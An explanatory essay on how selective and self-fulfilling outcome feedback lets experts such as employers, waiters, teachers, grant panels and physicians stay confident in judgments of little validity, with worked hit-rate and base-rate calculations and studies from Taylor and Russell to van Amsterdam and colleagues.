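# Selective and Self-Fulfilling Outcome Feedback in Expert Judgment

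## What experts see and do not see of their own results

Experts such as employers, admissions officers and physicians learn how good their judgment is mostly from outcome feedback, which is information about how the cases they judged turned out. This feedback is often selective, because experts see outcomes only for the cases they accepted, treated or chose. It can also be self-fulfilling, when acting on a judgment helps cause the outcome it predicted. Either way, an expert can collect years of good results even if their judgment predicts little or nothing. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1970s.

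An employer interviews 100 applicants and hires 20. A year later, 16 of the 20 are doing well, and he concludes that he can judge people, though he has seen results only for the applicants he hired.

| | Would do well if hired | Would do badly if hired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Rejected | unknown | unknown | 80 |

The bottom row has only a total. The missing entry is a counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to a case under the decision that the judge did not take. Some of the 80 found work elsewhere, but success in another job at another firm is a different outcome.

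The employer can work out two figures from the top row and the totals. His selection ratio, the share of cases he accepts, is 20 out of 100, or 20%. His hit rate, the share of accepted cases that succeed, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. He can learn little about his judgment from the hit rate unless he also knows the base rate, the share of all 100 applicants who would do well if he hired everyone. If *x* of the 80 rejected applicants would have done well, the base rate is (16 + *x*)/100. Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 80, the base rate can be anywhere from 16% to 96%.

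The employer claims that his judgments have validity, which is the correlation between a judgment and the outcome it predicts, over all the cases judged. When judgment and outcome are both yes-or-no, the correlation can be calculated from the four cells of the table. For this employer it is (64 − *x*) / (2√((16 + *x*)(84 − *x*))). Four possible values of *x* describe four employers whose judgments differ in validity.

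| Rejected applicants who would have done well | Base rate | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 80 | 20% | 0.75 |
| 24 of 80 | 40% | 0.41 |
| 64 of 80 | 80% | 0 |
| 80 of 80 | 96% | −0.41 |

All four lines fit what he has seen. If the third is true, he would have done just as well on average by picking names at random, and if the fourth is true, he would have done better that way.

Calibration, which is easy to confuse with validity, is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of judgments that prove correct. Suppose the employer had said he was 80% sure of each person he hired. Sixteen of the 20 did well, so his calibration is perfect on the cases he can check, even on the line where his validity is zero. Scoring calibration properly requires the answers for every case, and the employer doesn't know how the 80 people he rejected would have done. Laboratory experimenters usually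 do have all the answers. A textbook chapter in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes experiments in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people judge, for instance, whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. Across the series, people were 65 to 70% confident when they were right about half the time.

### Where the confidence comes from

The employer probably felt sure of his choices before any results came in. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) explained such confidence by arguing that people predict by representativeness. They pick the outcome that most resembles the evidence, and the better the match, the more confident they feel. An articulate, well-prepared applicant resembles a good employee, so an employer can feel confident without considering how often such applicants have turned out to be good employees.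 Kahneman and Tversky used the term "illusion of validity" for confidence in a judgment beyond what its validity warrants.

In one of their experiments, subjects read five short personality sketches of ninth-grade boys, supposedly written by a counsellor after an interview, and ranked nine fields of graduate study by how likely each boy was to have ended up there. The experimenters told one group that students like themselves got such predictions right about 55% of the time, and warned a second group that the figure was 27%. Asked for the probability that their own first choice was correct, the groups gave average answers of 70% and 56%. The warning lowered confidence, but the second group still put their chance of being right at about twice the rate they had been told. The warning also did not change their predictions. When evidence is weak, a sensible forecaster relies on the base rates,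 here the share of students in each field, but the warned group relied on them no more than the other group did.

The subjects had some idea of the base rates. When the experimenters told them only that a boy had taken part in the study and was now a graduate student, their rankings followed the base rates fairly closely (a correlation of .74). When they were given a description, even a poor one, they set that knowledge aside. An employer who would otherwise have asked how the average applicant turns out may well do the same after an interview.

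Coherent evidence increases people's confidence even when it is less informative. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' grades from two pairs of aptitude tests. They told them that all four tests predicted grades equally well, but that the tests in one pair correlated highly with each other and those in the other pair did not. The uncorrelated pair is more informative because its tests overlap less. If each test correlates 0.4 with grades and the two tests correlate *ρ* with each other, the best combination of them correlates 0.4 × √(2/(1 + *ρ*)) with grades. That is 0.57 when *ρ* is zero and 0.42 when *ρ* is 0.8. Yet subjects were more confident with the correlated pair, across the whole range of predicted scores. An interviewer's impressions of warmth, poise and fluency are probably correlated too, so all three may provide little more information than one, even though they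 feel like separate pieces of evidence.

People are also more confident in extreme predictions, and most confident when they predict outstanding success. Kahneman and Tversky point out that such predictions are the most likely to be far off, because intuitive forecasts do not move back towards the average as they should. Employers hire the candidates they rate highest, so their predictions about the people they hire are especially prone to this error.

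Knowing that their judgments have low validity apparently does not help experts much. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, trace the idea to Kahneman's service in the Israeli army in the 1950s, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He had a strong sense of getting to know each candidate, and his confidence in individual assessments did not weaken when statistics from the training school showed that their validity was close to zero. The 1973 paper describes a similar case, in which experienced officers on the army's selection board knew of research that put the validity of their assessments at about .20 to .40. They still predicted final grades that varied almost as widely as the real ones, except that they predicted too few failures. With a validity of .30, the best predictions would have had less than a third of that spread.

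These army stories count against explanations based on missing feedback alone, because people received statistical feedback and still felt confident in their judgments. But the stories are anecdotes, which are weaker evidence than the experiments. Even the board's officers predicted grades only for candidates who had passed, so nobody could check a forecast for the men they had turned away.

### Why experience does not correct it

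The subjects in the 1973 experiments made only a few judgments each and never learned how any of them turned out, so the studies don't show what a working professional would learn from years of results. In 1978, the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth asked how people can learn and keep confidence in a judgment that has little or no validity, even as outcomes keep coming in. They summarised their answer in a later review, *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981). Most of the outcomes that judges see are good, and they can be good for reasons unrelated to the judges' ability. In their formal model, this happened under a wide range of conditions.

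Part of the trouble is how people remember outcomes. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments with simulated opinion polls in which people remembered what they had seen as counts and did not convert the counts to rates. Working out a rate requires attention to the times when the event did not happen. An employer can easily remember sixteen good hires but would have to make a deliberate effort even to wonder about *x*. As the review notes of learning from experience in general, people often do not know that there is anything to learn.

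Hiring also suffers from two separate defects of feedback, which writers tend to run together because so many real decisions have both.

One problem is selective feedback, in which experts don't see outcomes for the cases they reject, but their choices don't alter the outcomes they do see. A geologist who drills at 20 of 100 sites and strikes oil at 16 is like the employer, because she has no outcomes for the other 80. Her drilling did not create the oil, so her 16 successes are facts about the sites, and she lacks only a comparison with the sites she rejected.

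Even the numbers in the accepted row, the only ones the employer can see, may not accurately measure how well he chose. If he gives the people he believes in good mentors and patient managers, some of the 16 may have done well because of that help. Being selected then has a treatment effect, meaning that it changes a person's chance of success whatever their prior quality. Similarly, a waiter who gives the best service to the customers he expects to tip well may receive good tips partly because of the service.

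Self-fulfilling feedback can mislead an expert even when no outcomes are hidden. Kahneman and Klein retell a case that Hogarth borrowed from the writer Lewis Thomas, about an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, and the ones he picked out fell ill because he had infected them. Nothing in the story suggests that he couldn't see what happened to the other patients. Even a complete record of his predictions and their outcomes would have made him look like a gifted diagnostician.

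### When experience does teach

Some experts are very good, and any account of why experience fails has to allow for them. Kahneman had spent his career showing that intuitive judgments go wrong, while Klein had studied fireground commanders and other professionals whose intuitions were good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition can become skilled if the environment is regular, meaning that cues bear a stable relation to what happens next, and if the person has an adequate opportunity to learn those cues. This requires long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. (They call a regular environment "high-validity", which is a different use of the word from the correlation defined above.) Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a similar consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under conditions that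 can be specified.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care seem to meet both conditions. Researchers found that some could identify infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but by asking about particular incidents, the researchers identified real cues, some of them new to the medical literature. Picking individual stocks does not meet the regularity condition, because a stock's price already reflects whatever useful information the public has. A regular environment can still involve chance. Kahneman and Klein count poker as regular because better play reliably improves the odds, even though any one hand can go wrong.

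Their paper also reports a survey of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. He found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, and poor performance among personnel selectors, college admissions officers, court judges and stockbrokers. Not seeing how rejected candidates turn out could explain the poor performance of selectors and admissions officers, but stockbrokers can look up the price of every share they passed over. Several of the jobs in the second group also involve predicting what people will do over months or years, which may be hard even with good feedback. So the survey doesn't show how much of the poor performance is due to poor feedback and how much to an irregular environment.

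Hogarth distinguishes between kind and wicked learning environments. The education blog Learning Spy quotes his early examples in *Is teaching a wicked game*. A meteorologist works in a kind environment because she soon learns whether her forecast was right. An emergency room physician works in a wicked one, which the blog explains as one where feedback is absent or biased. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) redefines the terms by comparing the setting where a person acquires information with the setting where they apply it. The environment is kind when the two match closely and wicked when they do not. An employer who learns from 20 applicants he liked and applies the lesson to all of the next 100 is in a wicked environment.

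Missing outcomes violate the condition that experts have an opportunity to learn. The environment may be regular, with cues in every application that would predict success very well, but the employer cannot find out whether he is using the right ones because he never sees how applicants who lack the cues he uses would have performed. He may still have skill, since a validity of 0.75 fits his table as well as a validity of zero. Gruning and Krueger, reviewing Soyer and Hogarth's book on misleading experience, argue that experts can know the limits of their experience in a wicked environment and still do discernibly better than non-experts.

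When a decision produces the outcome, the feedback does not meet the same condition. It may be rapid and plentiful, but it is not unequivocal, since every success is equally consistent with the expert having predicted the outcome and having caused it. Such feedback also makes the environment look regular when it may not be. The physician's hunches repeatedly preceded typhoid, so anyone who checked his ward for a stable relation between cue and outcome would have found one.

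More data fixes the first defect but can leave the second in place. Suppose the employer learns about the empty row, hires all 100 applicants the following year and records every result, but still gives the best mentors to his 20 favourites. Sixteen of the favourites do well, and so do 40 of the other 80. His table now has no gaps, and he calculates a validity of 0.24, but the difference in mentoring could account for all of it.

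## How to compute the success rate an expert with no skill would see

Suppose for now that being hired, including any mentoring that follows, does not change how well a person does. The employer with 16 good hires out of 20 can compare his 80% success rate with that of an employer with no skill, who hires the same number of people by drawing names from a hat. Those names are a random sample of the applicants, so on average the share who do well will equal the base rate. If 80% of applicants can do the job, drawing names gives an average success rate of 80%, however many people the employer hires.

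### How good outcomes build confidence in a poor judgment

In their 1978 paper, Einhorn and Hogarth analysed judgments people make to choose between actions. In the simplest version, a judge gives each case one overall evaluation, such as a mark out of 100 for each applicant, and accepts every case above a cutoff. The judge later learns how the accepted cases turned out. Good outcomes are positive feedback, which raises the judge's confidence, and bad outcomes are negative feedback, which lowers it. In the model, confidence depends on how much experience the judge has and on the frequency and importance of each kind of feedback.

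Nothing below the cutoff affects the judge's confidence, so confidence follows the hit rate. The hit rate depends partly on validity, and the 1981 review *Behavioral Decision Theory* lists the other factors as the base rate, the selection ratio and the treatment effect of selection. In the model, many combinations of these could make a judge overconfident and keep him overconfident.

A toy rule shows how this can happen. (It is an illustration, not Einhorn and Hogarth's own equation.) Let *h* be the hit rate and *w* the weight of one failure relative to one success, and let confidence settle at *h* / (*h* + *w*(1 − *h*)). Consider two employers:

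- Employer A has no skill, but 80% of his applicants can do the job, so his hit rate is 80%.
- Employer B has a validity of 0.3, but only half of her applicants can do the job. She hires half of them, and her hit rate is about 60%.

If failures and successes count equally, A's confidence settles at 0.80 and B's at 0.60. If each failure counts three times as much as a success, they settle at 0.57 and 0.33. A, who has no skill, is more confident either way because the rule uses the hit rate but not the base rate. A run of bad luck might shake him after 20 hires, but more experience doesn't help, because after 200 his hit rate will probably be close to 80% and his confidence will be stable. His confidence falls below one half only if a failure counts more than four times as much as a success.

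A is right that his next hire has an 80% chance of doing well, but wrong to credit his own judgment for it.

### The hit rate of a judge with some skill

To work out B's 60%, one needs an assumption about how judgments and outcomes vary together. The usual one is that they are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and a single correlation, *r*, describes the link between them. Here *r* is the validity. Measure the judgment *X* and the later performance *Y* on scales with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge accepts a case if *X* is above a cutoff *c*, and the case succeeds if *Y* is above a standard *t*. The selection ratio *s* is then the probability that *X* > *c*, the base rate *b* is the probability that *Y* > *t*, and

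hit rate = P(*X* > *c* and *Y* > *t*) / *s*

When *r* is zero, the top of the fraction is *s* × *b*, so *s* cancels and the hit rate is *b*. This holds for any distribution, not just bell curves, as long as acceptance carries no information about success.

For other values of *r*, you usually need a computer or a printed table to find the top of the fraction. But when the base rate and the selection ratio are both 0.5, *c* and *t* are both zero, and a simple formula works. If you plot the cases and rescale the plot so that the cloud of points is circular, the cases that are both accepted and successful fill a wedge with an angle of 90° plus arcsin(*r*). As a share of the full circle, with angles in radians, that is 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/2π. For a validity of 0.3, the wedge is about 107° wide and contains 0.2985 of all cases. Dividing by the selection ratio of 0.5 gives a hit rate of about 0.60,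 only ten points more than B would get by choosing at random.

Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, published tables of these hit rates for a wide range of conditions. They wanted to defend employment tests against what they considered undue pessimism. Psychologists often rated a test by its "efficiency", 1 − √(1 − *r*²), which is only 13% for a test with a validity of 0.50. Taylor and Russell instead looked at what an employer would gain from such a test. If half of a firm's present employees are satisfactory and it uses the test to hire the top-scoring 30% of applicants, 74% of the new employees will be satisfactory. If it hires only the top-scoring 10%, 84% will be.

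Their eleven tables cover base rates from 0.05 to 0.95, one per table. Each table gives the hit rate for eleven selection ratios and for validities from 0 to 1.

| Base rate | No skill | Validity 0.3, accepts half | Validity 0.3, accepts a fifth | Validity 0.6, accepts half | Validity 0.6, accepts a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 27% | 33% | 34% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 67% | 70% | 84% |
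| 80% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 94% | 98% |

Being more selective raises a judge's hit rate only if the judge has some skill. But differences in the base rate can easily outweigh differences in skill. When the base rate is 50%, a judge with a validity of 0.3 who accepts only the 5% of cases they rate highest has a hit rate of 74%. That is lower than the 80% a judge with no skill gets when the base rate is 80%.

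The base rate also depends on what the judge counts as success. Suppose an employer whose judgment has a validity of 0.3 hires a fifth of his applicants. His hit rate is 90% if success means meeting a standard that 80% of applicants could meet, but it drops to 33% if only 20% could meet the standard, even though he hired the same people. An expert who decides afterwards what counts as success can therefore produce almost any hit rate.

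### What sixteen good hires out of twenty could mean

Taylor and Russell started from a known validity and calculated the hit rate. Someone assessing an expert's record knows the hit rate and has to use the tables in reverse to find the validity, which differs for every base rate. The middle column below gives approximate validities, interpolated from the tables, for an employer who hires a fifth of his applicants and has a hit rate of 80%. The last column gives the chance that an employer with no skill would get at least 16 good hires out of 20 from a large pool of applicants with that base rate.

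| Base rate | Validity that gives an 80% hit rate | Chance of 16 or more out of 20 with no skill |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 63% |
| 70% | 0.2 | 24% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 40% | 0.7 | 0.03% |

For a base rate of 40%, the correlation here is 0.7, while the earlier calculation from the four cells of the employer's table gave 0.41 for the same record. The 0.41 is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts, being hired and doing well. The 0.7 is the correlation between the underlying scores, before the cutoff and the standard turn them into yes or no. Anyone comparing validities from different sources should check which kind they are.

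Small samples also make skill harder to detect. Employer B's true hit rate is 60% and her no-skill benchmark is 50%, so in 20 hires she can expect 12 successes, compared with 10 if she hired at random. But someone hiring at random would get 12 or more successes about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting her skill at the conventional 5% significance level, she would need the results of roughly 150 hires and the exact base rate. Taylor and Russell argued that even small validities can improve selection considerably, but a manager with a validity of 0.3 might never be able to see the improvement in her own results.

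### Why people rarely ask about the rejected cases

The employer could ask how the 80 applicants he turned away would have done. People rarely ask, partly because they remember outcomes as counts. *Behavioral Decision Theory* links this habit of ignoring non-occurrences to people's tendency not to look for evidence that could prove them wrong. This tendency extends beyond hiring and science. Einhorn and Hogarth ask how many people test their political or religious beliefs by reading newspapers and books that oppose them. Attempts to train people to look for such evidence had mostly failed by the time of the review, although one group of researchers reported some success.

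The employer sees his four bad hires, but he can't judge his skill from them, even if he studies them closely and feels that he is being self-critical. An employer with no skill and a base rate of 80% would also expect four failures in 20 hires, and so would a skilled employer with a base rate of 50%. The two would differ in how many of the people they rejected would have been good employees.

People also naturally judge a decision by how it turned out. Decision theorists advise them to judge the process instead, since outcomes depend partly on things nobody controls. Einhorn and Hogarth think this advice has merit but is strongly counterintuitive. Outcomes are visible and often unambiguous, whereas evaluating a process is complex and requires understanding the task correctly. When a good outcome follows soon after an action, people tend to infer that the action caused it.

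Higher stakes may not improve people's judgment. The review cites experiments in which higher payoffs did not necessarily reduce extreme overconfidence. It also cites clinicians, who presumably have reason enough to try hard, but whose predictions had low validity and did worse than statistical models. People might pay for expert help with an important judgment, but only if they realise that they need it. An employer whose hires mostly do well has no obvious reason to think it needs help.

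### When outcomes cannot correct a judgment

Einhorn (1982), in *Learning from experience and suboptimal rules in decision making*, asked how people's rules of judgment persist despite experience. He used the term "outcome-irrelevant learning structures", which *Behavioral Decision Theory* defines as tasks in which positive outcome feedback can be irrelevant, or even harmful, for correcting poor judgment when a person doesn't know how the task works or is seriously wrong about it.

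The employer's record could mean that he has a validity of about 0.5 and half of his applicants can do the job, or that he has no skill and 80% of them can. Both explanations imply an 80% hit rate, so the probability of exactly 16 successes in 20 is about 22% under both. If these are the only two explanations he is considering, he should be exactly as sure of his skill as he was before he hired anyone.

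Now suppose the true base rate is 80% but he is convinced it is 50%. He will calculate that someone with no skill would get exactly 16 successes less than 0.5% of the time, and conclude that the record favours skill over luck by about 47 to 1. The outcomes are the same as before, but his mistake about the base rate has made him much more confident in a judgment with no validity. Each further year of 80% success will increase his confidence.

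Einhorn and Hogarth compare this to superstition and point out that it isn't always clear what a good outcome reinforces. Their example is a shopper who uses a conjunctive rule, buying only products that meet a minimum on every feature. If she is happy with what she buys, she may become more attached to the rule, the particular products, or both, probably depending on how aware she is of using a rule. If she isn't aware of it, she is unlikely to think of buying a product that fails the rule to see whether she likes it just as much.

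### How far the argument goes

An expert with a high hit rate may still be skilled. If the base rate is 95%, a judge with no skill who accepts a fifth of cases has a hit rate of 95%, and a perfect judge has 100%. Skill can add at most five percentage points, and a few dozen outcomes are too few to tell where in that range an expert falls. The range is also narrow for experts who accept nearly everyone. With a base rate of 50% and a selection ratio of 95%, a judge with no skill has a hit rate of 50%, and a perfect judge has 53%. This is why Taylor and Russell recommend comparisons with both a selection method of no validity and one of perfect validity. A perfect judge's hit rate is 100% if the judge accepts no more cases than would succeed. Otherwise, it is the base rate divided by the selection ratio.

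A judge with considerable skill can also have a low hit rate. If only 5% of cases would succeed and the judge accepts 5% of all cases, a validity of 0.6 gives a hit rate of 31%, about six times the rate expected by chance. If confidence follows the hit rate, such a judge should be underconfident. So learning from good outcomes cannot explain overconfidence in fields where success is rare, unless selection itself improves the results or successes matter far more to people than failures.

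A judge who knew the base rate could allow for it, so the 1978 mechanism requires a judge who doesn't know the base rate or doesn't use it. Failing to use it seems fairly common. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects set aside base rates they knew once they had read a personality sketch, though they had no outcome feedback. Because the 1978 results come from a formal model, they show only that experience could sustain a worthless judgment, and experiments are needed to find out how often this happens. Someone auditing an expert's record doesn't need to settle this question, because the benchmark is the same however the expert became confident.

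### Working out the benchmark for a real record

The auditor should first define success, preferably using a definition the expert did not choose after seeing the results, and then find the base rate under that definition. The best source is a group of similar cases that someone accepted without using the judgment in question. Taylor and Russell mention firms that must hire nearly every applicant. A selection test is useless to such a firm, but the success rate among its hires is close to the base rate.

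In their tables, Taylor and Russell use the share of present employees who are satisfactory as the base rate, assuming that applicants resemble present employees. This works well enough for a new test if the firm previously hired more or less at random. If an earlier interviewer had some skill, the present employees are better than the applicants were, so the benchmark is too high and the expert looks worse than he is. Using the success rate of the expert's own past hires would be even worse, because it would compare his judgment with itself.

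An expert with no skill would see a success rate equal to the base rate. Multiplying the base rate by the number of accepted cases gives the expected number of successes from choosing at random. If being selected itself helps people succeed, the benchmark has to be higher by the amount that selection raises their success rate.

Suppose that during a labour shortage a few years ago the employer hired all 50 applicants, and 35 of them did well. His estimated base rate is 70%, so drawing names would give about 14 good hires out of 20. He had 16, two more than that, and someone with no skill would get 16 or more about 24% of the time. Taken at face value, an 80% hit rate with this base rate implies a validity of about 0.2. But 50 people is a small sample, and the true base rate could plausibly be from 57% to 83%. At the lower end his validity would be about 0.4, and at the upper end he would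 have done slightly better by drawing names. People who apply during a shortage may also differ from those who apply in an ordinary year.

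## How to tell a correct prediction from one that made itself true

The employer's benchmark of 14 good hires out of 20 is right only if being hired, and any mentoring that follows, does not change how well a person does. But experts often change the cases they pick. The waiter in Einhorn and Hogarth's *Behavioral Decision Theory*, for example, gives his best service to the customers he expects to tip well. He sees every tip, so selective feedback does not cause his mistake.

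### The waiter's experiment

Suppose good service gets a good tip 70% of the time and poor service 40% of the time, whoever the customer is. The waiter's predictions are then worthless. Out of 200 customers, he expects 100 to tip well and serves them well, and 70 of them leave a good tip. He serves the other 100 poorly, and 40 of them leave a good tip. His predictions seem to separate good tippers from bad ones, because the two groups' rates of good tips differ by 30 percentage points. He would calculate a validity of 0.30 from this record, even though it includes the outcome for every customer.

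Einhorn and Hogarth point out that the waiter could run an experiment by giving poor service to some of the customers he expects to tip well, and good service to some of those he expects to tip badly. The simplest way to do this crossed assignment is to toss a coin for each customer. He then compares customers who got the same service. If his predictions are worthless, 70% of the well-served customers and 40% of the badly served customers tip well, whichever tip he predicted, and the 30-point gap between his predicted good and bad tippers disappears.

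Other results are possible. Here are three explanations of his usual record, with the share of good tips each implies in the experiment. The last column gives the total if he serves 50 customers in each combination.

| What affects the tip | Expected good tipper, good service | Expected good tipper, poor service | Expected bad tipper, good service | Expected bad tipper, poor service | Good tips from 200 customers |
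|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the service | 70% | 40% | 70% | 40% | 110 |
| Only the customer | 70% | 70% | 40% | 40% | 110 |
| Service, but only for customers he picks out | 70% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 95 |

In his normal work he never gives poor service to a customer he likes the look of, or good service to one he doesn't, so he can't tell these explanations apart.

Einhorn and Hogarth say that to run the experiment, the waiter must be willing to lose income if his judgment is accurate. In this example, he loses income only if good service raises tips more among the customers he picks out. He would then get 95 good tips instead of his usual 110, and if a good tip is worth $5 more than a poor one, the experiment costs him $75. If tips depend only on the service or only on the customer, giving the good service to different customers doesn't change the total. But he can't know which explanation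 is true until he has run the experiment. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people who understood this dilemma would necessarily choose to learn.

The 70% and 40% are made up, and a real waiter's service probably affects tips less. In a review of tipping research for restaurant managers, Lynn (2003) concluded that servers' average tips are only weakly related to the average quality of their service. He also listed fourteen behaviours that servers can use to increase their tips, so a waiter could still get larger tips from his favourite customers in other ways.

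### What selection adds to the hit rate

For any judge who affects the cases he accepts,

hit rate = prior quality + treatment effect of selection

Prior quality is the success rate the accepted cases would have had without the help that comes with selection. It equals the base rate plus whatever the judge gains by choosing well. The treatment effect is how many percentage points the help adds to that rate, on average.

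If half of all cases would succeed without help, a selector with no skill who raises her accepted cases' chance of success by 20 percentage points has a hit rate of 70%. A selector with a validity of 0.3 who accepts half of the same cases and gives them no help has a hit rate of 60%. Anyone who assumed that the unskilled selector had no effect on her cases would calculate her validity as nearly 0.6.

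The treatment effect can also be negative. Some firms give their most promising recruits the hardest projects. If that lowers the recruits' chance of success by ten percentage points, the selector with a validity of 0.3 has a hit rate of 50%, the same as someone who picks at random.

Mentoring could account for the whole ten-percentage-point gap between the employer's 70% base rate and his 80% hit rate if he gives his chosen 20 the best mentors but gave ordinary managers to the 50 people he hired during the labour shortage.

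### How large the effects are

To measure a treatment effect of selection, researchers need people who were selected for reasons unrelated to their quality. *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) reports a 1965 experiment at an elementary school the researchers called Oak School. They told teachers that a test had identified children who were about to show a spurt in intellectual growth. No such test existed, and they had picked the children at random. The predictions therefore had no validity, and any systematic advantage for the named children had to come from the teachers' expectations.

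After a year, the 65 named children had gained an average of 12.2 IQ points and the other 255 had gained 8.4. A teacher who looked only at the named children would not have known that more than two-thirds of their gain would have happened without the prediction. The remaining 3.8 points came mostly from the youngest children. The named children gained 15.4 points more than their classmates in the first grade and 9.5 points more in the second. In the four higher grades, the difference ranged from −0.7 to 3.4 points.

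If a teacher had counted a gain of 20 IQ points as a spurt, the prediction would have been correct for 47% of the named children in the first two grades. Among the other children, 19% gained as much. The treatment effect is therefore 28 percentage points, but this estimate is based on only 19 named children, 7 of them in the first grade. Rosenthal repeated the experiment with Judy Evans in two middle-class schools in the Midwest and found no advantage in total IQ for the named children. On the reasoning part of the test, the named girls at Oak School had gained more than their classmates, but in the Midwest the named boys gained more and the named girls gained less.

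Later reviewers found smaller effects than those in Oak School's first two grades. In *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, Jussim and Harber (2005) concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies occur in classrooms but are typically small, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2, and are more likely to fade than to build up. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021), they found a significant effect in only slightly more than a third of the replications. That is still far more than chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold, unless many null results went unpublished. If half of all pupils are expected to do well and half of all pupils do, a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 means that the success rate is 10 to 20 percentage points higher among pupils expected to do well than among the rest. The 20-point effect in the example above is therefore at the top of the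 typical range for classrooms.

The effect also depends on what else the teacher knows. Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, combined 18 experiments and found an average advantage of 0.11 standard deviations, or less than two IQ points. When teachers had known their pupils for more than two weeks before hearing the prediction, the effect was practically zero. An interviewer's rating reaches a manager before the manager has worked with the new employee, which is when the classroom results suggest it would have the most effect.

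Jussim and Harber argue that teachers' expectations may predict results more because they are accurate than because they are self-fulfilling. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a prediction fulfilled itself just because it could have.

Success can also build on itself when the public responds to an early lead. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw no information about popularity. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they could see how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world, and the hits differed from one world to another. The best songs rarely did badly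 and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere in the popularity rankings.

In a real market, each song is launched only once. A talent scout whose backing gives a decent song an early lead will often see it succeed, but she can't see that a song she turned down might have done just as well. The experiment didn't measure how much one scout's backing affects a song's success. Downloading a song on a research website also costs less than buying an album, so people may have followed the crowd more readily than they would when spending their own money.

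*The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared early-career researchers in the Netherlands whose applications scored just above or just below the cutoff for a grant. Their review scores were nearly identical, so the two groups should have been about equally promising. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners accumulated more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers stopped competing for other grants. A panel that checked its winners' later funding could easily take it as proof that it had spotted talent.

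Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact*, made the same kind of comparison among junior applicants to the US National Institutes of Health and got a very different result. A near miss raised an applicant's chance of permanently disappearing from the agency's system by more than 10 percentage points. But the near-miss applicants who stayed went on to publish higher-impact work than the narrow winners.

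These two findings are compatible because the studies measured different outcomes. Winning a grant may well help a person win more grants without making the research better. The American result also has a selection problem, since the near-miss applicants who gave up may have been the weaker ones, leaving a stronger group to compare with all the winners. Wang and colleagues tried to allow for this and concluded that it did not explain the whole difference. Even so, a comparison among people who persevered warrants less confidence than one that includes everybody.

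### When a prognosis decides the treatment

In medicine, a prediction can determine whether a patient gets treated. Physicians sometimes withdraw life support from unconscious patients whom they expect to die or never recover. Suppose physicians predict that 40 of 100 such patients will die, and withdraw life support from all 40, who then die. Of the other 60, 45 survive. The predictions of death look perfect because all 40 patients with a fatal prognosis died.

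Now suppose that 10 of the 40 patients who lost life support would have survived if it had continued. The physicians' test would then have wrongly predicted death for 10 of the 55 patients who could have lived. The hospital's records would be the same if none of the 40 could have survived because, although they contain an outcome for every patient, they don't show what would have happened to those 40 with continued support.

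Hospitals also use statistical models to make such predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves treatment for the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

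The following figures are made up to show what happens to the model's apparent accuracy. Half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and radiotherapy does not improve their survival. The centre used to treat everyone but now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
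| Survival overall | 50% | 40% |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Discrimination is a model's ability to tell patients who will survive from those who won't. The usual measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises here because using the model has made patients with a poor prognosis worse off. A hospital that monitored only discrimination would conclude that the model was working better.

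Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simple setting where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In their simulations, the AUC could rise by more than 0.1 while patients were being harmed, even when the treatment's effect did not differ much between the two groups.

A rising AUC doesn't always mean that patients are worse off. If the centre had previously treated no one, and the treatment helped patients with slow-growing tumours, giving it to them would raise both their survival and the AUC. The AUC can also fall when patients do better. Doctors prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. If the drugs work, fewer of those people have heart attacks, and the predictions look less accurate.

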